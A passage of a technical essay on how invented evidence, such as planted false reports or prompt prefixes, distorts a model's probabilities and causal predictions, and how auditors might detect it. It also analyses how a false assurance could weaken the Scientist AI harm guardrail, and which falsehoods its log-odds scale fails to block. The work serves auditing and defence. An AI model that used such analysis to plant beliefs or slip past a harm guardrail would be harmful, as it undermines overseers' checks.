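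Real answers also contain ordinary errors. The gap between 1% and 2% is 0.70 in log-odds, only about two or three times the average error that Potash found in nearly coherent answers. A single answer of 1% would be suspicious, but several such answers to similar questions would be much better evidence.

### One odds factor for every kind of seal

Evidence about the leak itself can push the leak rate below the 2% floor, but a different restriction applies. A false all-clear might reach every dry plant and one in nine leaking plants, whatever the state of their seals. Of the 1,000 plants with defective seals, 500 leak and 500 do not. Conditioning on the all-clear keeps about 56 of the leaking plants and all the dry ones, so the leak rate among plants with defective seals falls from 50% to 10%. Of the 9,000 plants with sound seals, it keeps 20 of the 180 that leak and all 8,820 that do not,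 so their leak rate falls from 2% to about 0.23%.

In both groups, the odds of a leak (the probability of a leak divided by the probability of none) have fallen to one-ninth of what they were. This has to happen whenever the evidence bears only on whether there is a leak. Rigidity now fixes the probability of a defective seal given a leak, and given no leak. So Q(defective and leak) is Q(leak) × P(defective | leak), and similarly for no leak. Dividing one by the other gives

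new odds of a leak, if defective = k × old odds of a leak, if defective,

where k is the new overall odds of a leak divided by the old overall odds. The seal's condition does not enter into k, so the same factor applies to sound seals. It applies to plants with a sounding alarm too, where the probability of a leak falls from 56.8% to 12.7%.

Conditioning on such evidence therefore cannot lower the leak rate a model assigns to defective seals from 50% to 10% while leaving the rate for sound seals at 2%. The rate for sound seals must also fall, to about 0.23%.

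The factor k is a Bayes factor, which Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* defines as the ratio of new to old odds. It describes what someone learned better than their final probability does. In an example from Balázs Gyenis's *Bayes rules all* (2014), Alice and Bob both start with a probability of 2/3 for rain. They give RoboCop a 1/2 chance of getting wet if it rains and no chance otherwise. Alice lowers her probability of rain to 1/2, then raises her probability that RoboCop gets wet to 1/2. Bob sets the same two probabilities to 1/2 in the opposite order. Alice ends up with a probability of 1/2 that RoboCop gets wet, and Bob with 1/3.

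Alice and Bob must have had different evidence. Alice halved her odds of rain, from 2:1 to 1:1. Bob's first step had raised his probability of rain to 3/4, so to reach 1/2 he had to cut his odds from 3:1 to 1:1, which takes stronger evidence. Wagner, building on work by Hartry Field, shows that updates with the same Bayes factors give the same result in either order. So when someone plants several false reports in a model, the order doesn't affect the result.

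### A suitable partition always exists

So far we have known what the evidence was about, but someone auditing a suspect model usually has only P and Q and has to infer this from them. Diaconis and Zabell consider the same problem. Given another person's old and new probabilities, they look for a partition that would make the change a Jeffrey update. Their Theorem 2.2 implies that one always exists if P and Q give positive probability to the same states.

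We find the partition by computing the density ratio Q/P for every state and grouping all states with the same ratio into one cell. If the ratio is r throughout a cell E, then Q(A and E) = r × P(A and E) for every A, and Q(E) = r × P(E). Dividing the first equation by the second cancels r, so Q(A | E) = P(A | E), which is the rigidity condition.

This is also the coarsest partition that works. In any Jeffrey update, all states in a cell Eᵢ have the same ratio of new to old probability, Q(Eᵢ)/P(Eᵢ), so any other partition that works must split these cells further. In statistics, this is the minimal sufficient partition for distinguishing P from Q.

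Diaconis and Zabell illustrate this with a textbook problem from 1901. Three horses are in a race, and favourable news about the first reduces its chance of losing in the ratio 18 to 11. In the book's answer, the other two horses' chances of winning each shrink in the same ratio. These two horses therefore have the same density ratio, so the minimal partition has two cells, one for the favoured horse and one for its rivals.

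In the plant example, this procedure can identify what the false evidence is about. The inspection report's density ratios depend only on whether the seal is defective, so the minimal partition divides states by the condition of the seal. The all-clear gives ratios of about 0.12 for states with a leak and 1.06 for the rest.

Suppose a distortion lowers the leak rate of defective seals from 50% to 10% but leaves the proportion of defective seals and the leak rate of sound ones unchanged. The probability of a defective seal with a leak falls from 5% to 1%, a ratio of 0.2. The probability of a defective seal without a leak rises from 5% to 9%, a ratio of 1.8. For sound seals the ratio is 1. The distortion is therefore a Jeffrey update on these three cells, even though it violates both the restriction on evidence about seals and the restriction on evidence about leaks.

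| | Reference model | False inspection report | False all-clear | Only the defective leak rate changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal is defective | 10% | 1.2% | 5.9% | 10% |
| Leak, if defective | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Leak, if sound | 2% | 2% | 0.23% | 2% |
| Leak overall | 6.8% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| Highest possible probability of evidence with this effect | – | 91% | 94% | 56% |

The last row gives the maximum probability of the evidence, which is one divided by the largest density ratio. For the new distortion, this is 1/1.8, or 56%. Evidence that reaches this maximum would keep one in nine of the leaking plants with defective seals, all the dry plants with defective seals, and five in nine of the plants with sound seals. A message that is most common at dry plants with defective seals and least common at leaking ones would be odd, but it is consistent with the rules of probability.

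The limit on conditional probabilities therefore binds only if we fix the partition in advance. If we choose the cells after seeing the distortion, we can explain any distortion that keeps the prior's zeros. In the extreme case, every state has its own ratio and needs its own cell. Jeffrey comments that using this finest partition amounts to starting from scratch, because the rule then contributes nothing. By the result on the Bayes blind spot, almost all distributions fall into this extreme case. Small errors in a model's answers would put nearly any distortion there too, so in practice an auditor would have to look for ratios that are roughly equal.

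In *A Joint Characterization of Belief Revision Rules*, Dietrich, List and Bradley (2012) distinguish Jeffrey revision, in which someone learns new probabilities for the cells of a partition, from Adams revision, in which someone learns a new conditional probability but nothing new about the condition itself. For example, someone who hears that a weather forecast is less reliable than they thought might change the probability of rain given a rainy forecast but not the probability of a rainy forecast. Changing only the leak rate of defective seals, as in the last column of the table, is an Adams revision. Dietrich and colleagues derive both rules from the same two principles: the new beliefs must fit what was learned, and beliefs that the experience gives no information about must not change.

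The two descriptions of that column give identical probabilities. Calling it an Adams revision is more natural if we take the message to be about a leak rate, but the three-cell Jeffrey update shows that an ordinary event could have the same effect. An auditor therefore cannot rule out evidence just because a single conditional probability has moved.

A perfect match between the conditional probabilities doesn't prove that the model learned from evidence. Diaconis and Zabell show that, among all distributions with the required cell probabilities, the Jeffrey update is the closest to P on several standard measures of distance. Any process that gives the cells new probabilities and otherwise changes the model as little as possible, by one of these measures, will therefore leave the same conditional probabilities fixed, even if it doesn't resemble learning from evidence.

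### Can later evidence undermine earlier evidence?

If a statement is independent of every cell before a Jeffrey update, it is still independent of them afterwards. Its probability conditional on each cell was the same, and rigidity keeps it the same, so reweighting the cells doesn't change the statement's overall probability. Weisberg, in *Commutativity or Holism?*, considers this a serious problem because it seems to prevent us from discovering that our earlier evidence was unreliable.

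Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, explains the objection with an example. Sabeen is about to look at a cube that is equally likely to be red or green. She is 90% sure that the lighting is normal, and she considers the lighting independent of the cube's colour. The cube looks red, which raises her probability that it is red to, say, 95%. She then notices a trick light that can make an object look any colour, so her probability should drop back to 50%. But if she responded to the cube's appearance with a Jeffrey update on "red" and "green", lighting and colour are still independent in her new probabilities, so noticing the trick light leaves her at 95%.

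This matters for invented evidence because an obvious way to rid a model of a false belief is to discredit the belief's source. To see when that works, suppose that 80% of the inspectors examine the seal and are always right, while the other 20% never look and toss a coin. Overall, they still pass 10% of defective seals and 90% of sound ones, so the false report has the same effect on the plant as before. We can compare this with a Jeffrey update on the seal alone that lowers the probability of a defect by the same amount.

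| | Conditioning on "inspection passed" | Jeffrey update on the seal alone |
|---|---|---|
| Seal is defective | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Leak | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Inspector never looked | 12.2% | 20% |
| Seal is defective, if the inspector never looked | 10% | 1.2% |
| Leak, if the inspector never looked | 6.8% | 2.6% |

Conditioning on the inspector never having looked completely removes the distortion in the first model but has no effect on the second. The two models give the same answers to every question about only the seal, leak and alarm, and differ only on questions that include the inspector.

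Several philosophers think this refutes Weisberg's objection. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applies the Jeffrey update to a partition for which rigidity clearly fails. Rigidity also fails for the seal partition in the inspection example, because the report lowers the probability that the inspector never looked, given a sound seal, from 20% to 11%. So once we ask about inspectors, the seal alone is no longer a suitable partition, but the four combinations of seal and inspector are.

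*Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning* (Miller 2016) makes a similar proposal for colour perception. Rigidity fixes only the probabilities conditional on whole cells. If the cells are combinations such as "the bike is green and I am on drugs that distort colours", an experience can create a connection between the parts of a combination. Miller admits that the rule then determines less, because someone has to supply the new probabilities of the combinations. Suppose a glance at a ball makes it 70% likely to be red and 90% likely to be spherical. The probability that it is both could be anything from 60% to 70%, and the rule doesn't determine the value.

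Huber (2014) gives a blunter defence in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*. If "red" and "not red" are the whole partition, the change in the observer's beliefs may, as far as she can tell, have come from testimony or clairvoyance, or may have been irrational. Huber concludes that she has no reason to revise her belief when she learns about the lighting, because she doesn't know that her eyesight was involved. The second model in the table is in the same position, because it has become confident about the seal without any record of an inspection.

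Gallow accepts the objection and proposes a new rule. What Sabeen learns depends on which background theory is true. If the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red, and if the light is a trick, she has no evidence about the colour. She should therefore condition within each theory separately and leave the probabilities of the theories unchanged. Her probability of red becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and it drops to 0.5 when she discovers the trick light.

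This differs from conditioning on the statement "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red". That would exclude only a green cube in normal light, so the probability of a trick light would rise from 10% to 18%. It would rise by the same amount if the cube looked green. Gallow points out that a bookie could exploit this. Before she looks, he could sell her a bet for $99 that pays $110 if the lighting is normal, then buy it back for $90 afterwards, whatever colour she sees.

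Under the simple form of Gallow's rule, an experience never changes the probability of a background theory, which is implausible if, say, the trick light usually makes things look red. A more general version gives each theory a weight for how well the evidence confirms it. Huber shows that both versions are Jeffrey updates on a finer partition that combines each theory with its evidence or the negation of its evidence. *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* also argues that the rule is a special case of Jeffrey's and is itself rigid. So Gallow's rule does not extend the range of possible distortions, but it offers a way to fill in the numbers that Miller leaves open.

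Another reply is that, for finite partitions, the contrast between Jeffrey updates and conditioning disappears in a larger space. Gyenis proves that any such Jeffrey update can be obtained by conditioning on some event in an extended space, and that the same holds for Gallow's rule. This follows from the theorem on bounded ratios, because finitely many cells have only finitely many ratios. The result can fail with infinitely many cells. For example, setting the probability of each possible number of accidents by hand can turn a Poisson distribution into a geometric one, which conditioning cannot do even in an extended space.

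Dietrich and colleagues object to enlarging the space so freely. Their example is an Olympic sprinter who raises the probability of winning gold from 25% to 75% after feeling overwhelmingly strong. To treat this as conditioning, we must assume the sprinter had already assigned a probability to having that feeling and still losing, even if the feeling was entirely new. They argue that a person with simple beliefs and a more complex rule for updating them will behave differently from one with elaborate beliefs who always conditions.

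That is a good objection to a theory of how people learn. It has less force when the question is which distortions an invented event could produce, because the event need not already be in the model. The second model in the inspection table could result from conditioning on a bare event that occurs with probability 0.1 if the seal is defective and 0.9 if it is sound, whatever the inspector did. So a false belief that survives the discrediting of its apparent source may still result from conditioning on invented evidence that had nothing to do with that source.

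## Causal mechanisms that reweighting leaves in place

Half of the plants with defective seals leak, so the probability of a leak is 50% whether an inspector finds a defective seal or an engineer deliberately fits one. Hearing the alarm raises the probability of a leak from 6.8% to 56.8%, but pressing its test button leaves the probability at 6.8%, because alarms don't cause leaks.

Invented evidence can badly distort a model's predictions about what someone will observe. It has less effect on predictions about what will happen when someone intervenes, because conditioning changes how common each state of the world is in the model, but not the mechanisms that produce those states.

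### Functions and background factors

A structural causal model calculates each variable from its direct causes and a background factor, which stands for everything else that affects it. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) defines such a model by its variables, a function for each of them, and a probability distribution under which the background factors are independent. All the randomness comes from the background factors, because the functions determine everything else once those factors have values.

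To write the plant this way, we give the seal, the leak and the alarm each a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The seal is defective if its number is below 0.1. The plant leaks if the leak's number is below 0.5 when the seal is defective, or below 0.02 when the seal is sound. The alarm sounds if its number is below 0.9 when there is a leak, or below 0.05 when there isn't. These rules reproduce all the earlier probabilities.

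Setting a variable by hand replaces its function with a constant. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013) describes this operation, written do(x), as replacing the mechanism that connects a variable to its causes. The other functions stay the same, so the change spreads only to the variable's effects, which *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) calls "forward-tracking". Pressing the test button replaces the alarm's function with the constant "sounds". The functions for the seal and the leak don't involve the alarm, so the probability of a leak stays at 6.8%.

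Suppose a plant with a defective seal has leaked, and its owner asks whether it would have leaked with a sound one. Judea Pearl's procedure for such questions has three steps. As *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) explains, abduction updates the background factors on the evidence, action replaces one mechanism, and prediction works out the answer in the altered model. Here, abduction limits the leak number to values below 0.5, and action sets the seal to "sound". In the prediction step, the plant leaks only if its number is below 0.02, which has probability 0.02/0.5, or 4%.

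*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) notes that the procedure still works when a step is empty. Without abduction, it predicts the result of an intervention on an average plant, and without action, it is ordinary conditioning. So a model that conditions on an invented report performs abduction on false evidence without changing any of its functions. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes abduction as "biasing" the background variables, a word that fits invented evidence well.

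Chen and colleagues construct the model that results from conditioning. It keeps the original functions, updates the distribution of the background factors, and merges any factors that the evidence has made dependent. They prove that its predictions about what would have happened under any intervention match the original model's predictions for the cases in which the evidence holds.

### What the evidence must not be about

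We usually observe only the variables, not the functions. Conditioning is guaranteed not to change the probability of a variable given all its direct causes if the evidence concerns neither the variable nor any of its effects. Once we know the direct causes, only the variable's own background factor is uncertain, and such evidence contains no information about it.

| Invented evidence | Seal is defective | Leak, if defective / if sound | Alarm, if leak / if no leak |
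|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% / 2% | 90% / 5% |
| "Inspection passed" | 1.2% | 50% / 2% | 90% / 5% |
| False all-clear about the leak | 5.9% | 10% / 0.23% | 90% / 5% |
| "The alarm is silent" | 5.9% | 9.5% / 0.21% | 0% / 0% |

Evidence about a variable changes the figures for that variable and everything upstream of it, but not the figures further downstream. If an auditor knows that the evidence was about the seal, a changed alarm rate means that conditioning cannot be the sole cause of the distortion.

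A leak rate can change without any change in the mechanism that causes leaks. For example, the all-clear lowers the leak rate among defective seals to 10%. An engineer might then pick one of the remaining plants at random and fit a defective seal. About 94% of these plants have sound seals, and nearly all of those are dry, so the all-clear is almost no evidence about how a dry plant with a sound seal would behave with a defective one. If each plant's leak number is a lasting feature of the plant, such as the quality of its pipework, the probability of a leak after the swap is 46.8%. The distorted model is therefore almost right about defective seals that an engineer fits, even though it is wrong by a factor of five about those that an inspector finds.

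### A correlation without an effect

Someone tosses two fair coins, and the model conditions on a false report that at least one landed heads. Three equally likely outcomes remain: heads-heads, heads-tails and tails-heads. The second coin is heads with probability 2/3 overall, but with probability 1 if the first is tails and 1/2 if the first is heads. Conditioning on the report has therefore made two independent coins negatively correlated.

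If someone turns the first coin over by hand so that it shows tails, the second coin is still heads with probability 2/3, because its function depends only on its own background factor. The invented report has changed the odds for that factor and correlated it with the first coin's factor. Turning the first coin over changes neither factor, so the coins are correlated without the first having any effect on the second.

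*When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) gives a medical example. Blood glucose and hearing are independent in the general population. Because both contribute to Alzheimer's disease, a study enrols only people with a high combined score. The two are correlated among the participants, but a treatment that lowers glucose leaves the distribution of hearing unchanged.

The result depends on the order of events. If the rule "at least one head" still applies after someone sets the first coin to tails, the second coin must be heads. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pair of random bits and keeps only the cases in which the two are equal. Setting one bit to 0 then forces the other to be 0, although neither bit causally affects the other.

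Chen and colleagues show that the order in which we condition on evidence and set a variable matters only if the variable is a cause of the evidence. In one of their examples, a treatment raises an outcome by α through an intermediate variable and by β directly. If we first condition on the intermediate variable and then set the treatment, the treatment's effect is α + β, because the intermediate variable can still change. If we set the treatment first, conditioning holds the intermediate variable fixed and the effect is only β.

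False evidence about the future can create an effect, although a false report about the past cannot. A model that conditions on "the plant will not leak next year" will predict no leak whichever seal an engineer fits, so it will conclude that seals make no difference.

The Scientist AI guardrail compares the probability of harm with and without the release of an answer. Bengio and colleagues treat a released answer as a variable that someone sets, so the comparison is between two interventions. Suppose the probability of harm is 30% with the release and 5% without it, and the model conditions on a false assurance that is 100 times as likely if no harm occurs as if it does. The assurance depends only on whether harm occurs, so it divides the odds of harm by 100 in both cases. The probabilities fall to 0.43% and 0.05%, and the gap between them shrinks from 25 percentage points to less than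 half a point. On the log-odds scale that Bengio and colleagues use, the gap does not change. Using that scale protects the guardrail against this kind of falsehood, unless the assurance rules out harm completely. It does not protect against a false report that the answer is useless to an attacker.

### Telling selection from a changed mechanism

In statistics, "selection" means keeping some cases and discarding others. Conditioning on invented evidence has the same mathematics, so methods for detecting selection in data may also help an auditor. In the coin example, these methods have to distinguish selection from rigging. In the last row of the table, someone has rigged the coins so that the first lands heads two-thirds of the time and the second always lands heads when the first lands tails.

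| | Second coin is heads | Second is heads, if the first lands tails | Second is heads, if someone sets the first to tails | First is heads, if someone sets the second to tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, independent coins | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| False report about past tosses | 67% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Rule that still applies after the setting | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rigged second coin | 67% | 100% | 100% | 67% |

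The three distorted models give the same probability to every combination of heads and tails, but they differ on what would happen if someone set each coin to heads or tails.

Setting only one coin may not be enough, because if an auditor sets only the second, the false report and the rigged coin give the same result. *When Selection Meets Intervention* makes the same point about hearing and glucose. Experiments on both variables can show whether hearing affects glucose or selection has correlated them, but an experiment on glucose alone cannot. The paper's algorithm, CDIS, combines ordinary and experimental data to recover causal links when selection came before the experiment. In simulations, the links it found had an average precision above 0.7 in most settings, while existing methods generally stayed below 0.65.

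Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-treatment Selection*, study selection that happens after an experiment, as when biologists alter a gene and then measure only the cells that pass quality control. Such selection can look just like causation, because changing one variable shifts the other while the other's distribution given the first stays the same. Experimenters can distinguish the two by changing each variable in turn. Selection on both variables produces this pattern whichever one they change, while causation produces it only when they change the cause. In the table, the rule that still applies gives 100% in both of the last two columns, and the rigged coin gives 100% in only one.

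Carey and colleagues point out that an experiment on a single variable can reveal a filter that is still in force. Suppose someone sets the first coin by a fair lottery. A model that still applies the "at least one head" rule will give this coin a 67% probability of heads, when the lottery guarantees 50%. An auditor could query a world model about such an experiment, which is much cheaper than running a trial, provided the model treats "sets" as an intervention.

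A hidden common cause is harder to separate from a false report about the past. If a concealed device picks one of the three permitted outcomes and places both coins accordingly, the result matches the report's row exactly. Chen and colleagues accept this and represent both with a two-headed arrow. Carey and colleagues object that this loses information, because the two behave differently under intervention while the filter still applies. Chen and colleagues avoid wrong answers by ruling out interventions on any cause of the selection. They also show that an ordinary structural causal model cannot, in general, represent what happens when someone sets such a variable while the filter still applies.

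Methods that work without experiments need other assumptions. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) compares data from several contexts, such as different laboratories, and assumes that few mechanisms differ between contexts and that mechanisms change independently. Under selection, a change in one mechanism also shows up in the variables upstream of it, which doesn't happen in unbiased data. The paper's STRUBI algorithm uses such patterns to distinguish selection from hidden common causes, and did so correctly on cell-signalling data. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2025) shows that the ranks of covariance matrices can sometimes distinguish selection from hidden variables even when both imply the same independences.

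*Causal Discovery Under Hard Selection Bias* (2026) looks for properties of the original distribution that survive when selection removes all data outside some region. It proposes the score, the slope of the logarithm of the probability density. Inside the region, conditioning divides the density by a constant, which doesn't affect the slope. This works only if the selection is a sharp cut in the variables themselves. Conditioning on the inspection report isn't such a cut, because it keeps some plants in every state, and it would change the score of a comparable continuous model.

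### When units respond differently

Evidence can change the average effect of an action without changing any causal function. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a car starts if its battery is charged and its starter works. Suppose each part fails independently in 10% of cars. If a mechanic fits a charged battery in a randomly chosen car, it will start with probability 90%. Now the mechanic hears, falsely, that this car failed to start this morning. 19% of all cars fail to start, and 9% fail only because of a dead battery, so the probability that a charged battery will fix this one drops to 9/19, or about 47%. The false report changes the probabilities of which parts have failed, but the car still starts under the same conditions.

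For a yes-or-no cause and a yes-or-no effect, a unit can respond in only four ways. The effect can follow the cause, do the opposite, always occur or never occur. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) uses these response types as the background factor in Pearl's procedure. For example, if neither the cause nor the effect occurred, the only possible types are that the effect follows the cause or that it never occurs.

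By the rules above, 2% of plants leak with either seal, 48% leak only with a defective one, and 50% never leak. The average effect of fitting a defective seal instead of a sound one is therefore 48 percentage points. Evidence about the plants' pipework could raise this to 100 points, by implying that every plant leaks only with a defective seal, or lower it to zero. It could not make the effect negative, because the prior contains no plant in which a defective seal prevents a leak.

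The leak rates alone don't determine these proportions. The share of plants that leak with either seal could be anything from 0% to 2%, so the answer to the owner's question about the leaking plant could be anything from 0% to 4%. Two reference models can give the same predictions for every observation and experiment but different answers about what would have happened in a particular case. An auditor who uses such a question as a test must know which response types the prior allows.

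### Tampering with the mechanism

A model can be uncertain about a mechanism. Suppose it gives a one in 1,000 chance that someone has wired the alarm to sound all the time, whatever the plant is doing. Conditioning on a false report that this has happened raises the alarm's rates of 90% and 5% both to 100% and leaves the probability of a leak at 6.8%, just as pressing the test button would. Conditioning appears to have rewritten a mechanism, using a report with a surprisal of about 10 bits.

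Philip Dawid treats every intervention this way. In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014), each variable that someone could set has a companion variable. The companion is "idle" when nobody intervenes and otherwise takes the imposed value. Pressing the test button then means conditioning on the alarm's companion variable. Pearl's rules for reasoning about interventions follow from ordinary conditional independence. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) also argues that these rules need only probability theory and a definition of interventions.

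If intervening is a kind of conditioning, invented evidence can change a mechanism when the prior gives that change a positive probability. Dawid's companion variables usually have no probability of their own, because they record a decision rather than a chance event. But a broad world model will assign a probability to "someone has rewired the alarm", and false evidence can then raise it. The claim that conditioning preserves mechanisms therefore applies to the most detailed functions in the prior, including those that describe how the alarm behaves with and without tampering.

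Conditioning on tampering gives the same result as setting the mechanism by hand only if the tampering is independent of the rest of the plant. If workers mostly rewire the alarm after noticing a leak, a report of rewiring is also evidence of a leak, and the probability rises above 6.8%. An auditor who finds an altered mechanism can therefore check the probabilities the model assigns to the likely causes of the alteration. If conditioning produced it, those probabilities should have shifted too. Editing a network's weights could, in principle, change the mechanism without shifting them.

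### One seal or a law about seals

Whether a distortion needs improbable evidence depends on whether it concerns particular cases or the law that covers them. Lowering the probability that one defective seal leaks from 50% to 10% takes evidence with a surprisal of at least 0.85 bits, because the largest ratio of new to old probability is 0.9/0.5.

Suppose there are 100 defective seals, and the model is certain that each leaks with probability 50%, independently of the others. Making them leak independently with probability 10% takes 100 times as many bits of evidence as for one seal, or 85. Most of these bits are needed only to get a detail right. The outcome whose probability must increase by the largest factor is the one in which no seal leaks, and its probability is only 0.003% even in the distorted model.

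An approximate version takes fewer bits of evidence. If we require only that each seal leaks with probability 10%, and let the leaks depend on one another, it still takes at least 53 bits, which is 100 times the average log density ratio for one seal (0.53 bits). A false report that no more than ten of the 100 seals leak takes 56 bits, close to this minimum, and gives an average leak rate of 9.9%. The report doesn't change the prediction for the 101st seal, because the model still assigns probability 1 to the 50% law.

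Distorting the model's predictions takes far fewer bits of evidence if the model isn't certain how often defective seals leak. Suppose it gives a probability of 1% to a rival theory that they leak only 10% of the time. Making this theory certain takes 6.6 bits of evidence, whether the distortion covers 100 seals or a million.

| Distortion | Minimum price in bits |
|---|---|
| One seal leaks with probability 10% | 0.85 |
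| 100 seals do, independently, when the 50% law is certain | 85 |
| 100 seals do, with any dependence, when the 50% law is certain | 53 |
| All defective seals do, when a rival law has a prior of 1% | 6.6 |

For 13 or more seals, a false law has a lower surprisal than any evidence about the individual seals with the same effect would have if the 50% law were certain. Evidence can also support the false law without mentioning it. For example, a fabricated test record in which two of 20 defective seals leaked has a surprisal of 8.4 bits and raises the probability of the rival theory from 1% to 94%. This changes every later prediction about defective seals, as well as the predictions about what will happen when an engineer fits one.

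Real data can undo such a distortion as long as the true law still has some probability. If false evidence has raised the rival theory from 1% to 99%, each real test of a defective seal moves the odds back by 0.74 bits on average, so about 18 tests would return the theory to 1%. If the evidence has made the rival theory certain, no number of tests can lower its probability, because the true 50% law now has probability zero.

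## Evidence restricted to what a model can read

A plant model could receive a fabricated record of 20 seal tests as input. Some other events are valid evidence in theory, but no input expresses them. Suppose a network has learned to predict coin flips and accepts only heads and tails. Someone can give it "heads, tails, tails", but not "this coin lands heads about 20% or about 80% of the time", because no sequence of flips expresses that.

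The theorem on superconditioning allows any event as evidence, but a sequence predictor can condition only on sequences of its own symbols.

### How a prefix becomes evidence

Suppose training repeatedly picks a task θ with probability P(θ), such as a coin with a certain bias (its probability of heads), and draws a sequence x from that task. The network gives the sequence a probability π(x) and incurs a loss of −log π(x). In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) derive the best possible network. Nothing in the input identifies the task, so the average loss depends only on how often each sequence occurs overall:

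P(x) = the sum over all tasks of P(θ) × P(x | θ).

The average loss is lowest when π(x) = P(x) for every sequence. This P is a Bayesian mixture, which predicts the next symbol by averaging the predictions of all the tasks, weighted by each task's probability given the symbols so far. Each new symbol therefore changes the weights as conditioning would, although nobody programmed the network to do this.

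If training uses every coin bias from 0 to 1 equally often, the ideal probability that the next flip is heads, after k heads in n flips, is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is 50% before any flips and 2/8, or 25%, after one head in six flips.

A prefix is a sequence of made-up flips that someone places in front of the real input. The network processes them in the same way as real flips, so a prefix is invented evidence, and the training mixture is the prior.

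All this describes the optimum of training, which a real network may not reach. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) notes that it is far from clear in theory whether a network can represent the ideal predictor or whether training will find it. But in the experiments of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020), trained networks behaved like ideal predictors and even had a similar computational structure.

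Short prefixes can express very little. There are 64 sequences of six flips, but they produce only seven different distributions, because the ideal predictor responds only to the number of heads. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) proves a general version of this limit. In its example, a patient reports pain on a ten-point scale, but the right treatment depends on the pain's exact severity. The system cannot distinguish severities that share a score, which leaves an average error that training cannot remove.

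### One coin or two

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, tested what prefixes can do to trained networks. They trained a small Transformer (the architecture behind most language models) and a small LSTM (an older design that updates a memory after each symbol) on sequences of 100 flips from coins of uniformly random bias. They then tried to adapt each network first to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time, and separately to an equal mixture in which each sequence comes from either that coin or one that lands heads 80% of the time.

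They compared four kinds of prefix, each six positions long:

- Real flips, for which they tried all 64 sequences.
- Blends, where a position can be, say, 70% heads and 30% tails.
- Arbitrary pairs of numbers in place of the two that encode heads or tails.
- Soft prompts, which skip the input encoding and place a vector of 128 numbers at each position inside the network.

For the last three, they adjusted the numbers by gradient descent on target sequences of 50 flips. They also tried tuning the network's weights instead. They tuned all the weights, only the input or output layers, or, in the Transformer, small additions to the attention weights (a method called LoRA). They repeated each tuning run ten times and tested the results on 2,048 sequences of 200 flips.

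They measured cumulative regret, the extra log loss compared with an oracle that knows which coin is in use. The lowest possible regret is zero for the single coin and approaches one bit for the mixture, because even the best predictor has to identify which of the two coins is in use.

On the single coin, soft prompts were the only prefixes to reach the optimum in both networks, and they did only slightly worse beyond the 50 flips used for tuning. Most of the weight changes also worked well. Prefixes of real flips failed largely because they were too short. An exact Bayesian predictor with no prefix has a regret of 2.1 bits over 50 flips. The best six-flip prefix, with one head and five tails, reduces this to 0.8 bits, and a prefix with 20 heads in 100 flips would reduce it to 0.05 bits.

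On the mixture, no type of prefix reached the optimum. Soft prompts improved on the unmodified networks, but lengthening them from 6 to 25 positions made little difference. Retraining all the weights reached the optimum, as did LoRA on the Transformer and two of the methods that changed only the LSTM's input or output layers.

### Why no series of flips describes two coins

Conditioning on k heads in n flips multiplies the probability of each bias θ by a factor proportional to θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k). This factor has one peak, at k/n, which narrows as n grows. Reaching the target requires a factor with two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, and almost nothing between them, which no choice of k and n produces.

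Genewein and colleagues generalize the argument. If the logarithm of the prior density never curves upward, adding evidence from coin flips keeps it that way, so a second peak cannot appear. They also show that, from a uniform prior, the variance of the bias after n flips is at most 1/(4n), so belief concentrates on one coin whatever the flips are.

Unrestricted evidence can easily produce two peaks. The event "the bias is within 0.01 of 0.2 or 0.8" covers two intervals of length 0.02, so its prior probability is 0.04, or 4.6 bits of surprisal. Conditioning on it gives almost exactly the target.

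The table gives the regret of an exact Bayesian predictor, starting from the uniform prior, over 100 flips from the two-coin mixture.

| Evidence | Prior probability | Regret in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.6 |
| 20 of 100 earlier flips were heads | 1% | 28 |
| 50 of 100 earlier flips were heads | 1% | 15 |
| Either 20 or 80 of 100 earlier flips were heads | 2% | 1.1 |
| The bias is within 0.01 of 0.2 or 0.8 | 4% | 1.0 |
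| Best possible predictor | – | 1.0 |

A prefix with 20 heads makes the predictor very accurate on one of the coins and very inaccurate on the other. A prefix with 50 heads makes it predict a fair coin, which is wrong for both.

The restriction rules out even the evidence in the fourth row, which is only about flips and nearly reaches the optimum. That evidence is an "either/or" statement about two sets of sequences, and a prefix has to be one particular sequence. Someone with two copies of the network could give each a different prefix and combine their predictions, shifting weight toward whichever copy predicts better. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2026) suggests combining several prompted predictors like this.

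They also searched for the best prefix of up to 100 flips for various two-coin mixtures, again starting from a uniform prior. For coins of 40% and 60%, the best prefix has 11 heads and 11 tails, which concentrates belief loosely around 50%. For 33% and 67%, it has three of each, and for 25% and 75%, one of each. For 20% and 80%, the best prefix is empty.

### Missing tasks and unusual priors

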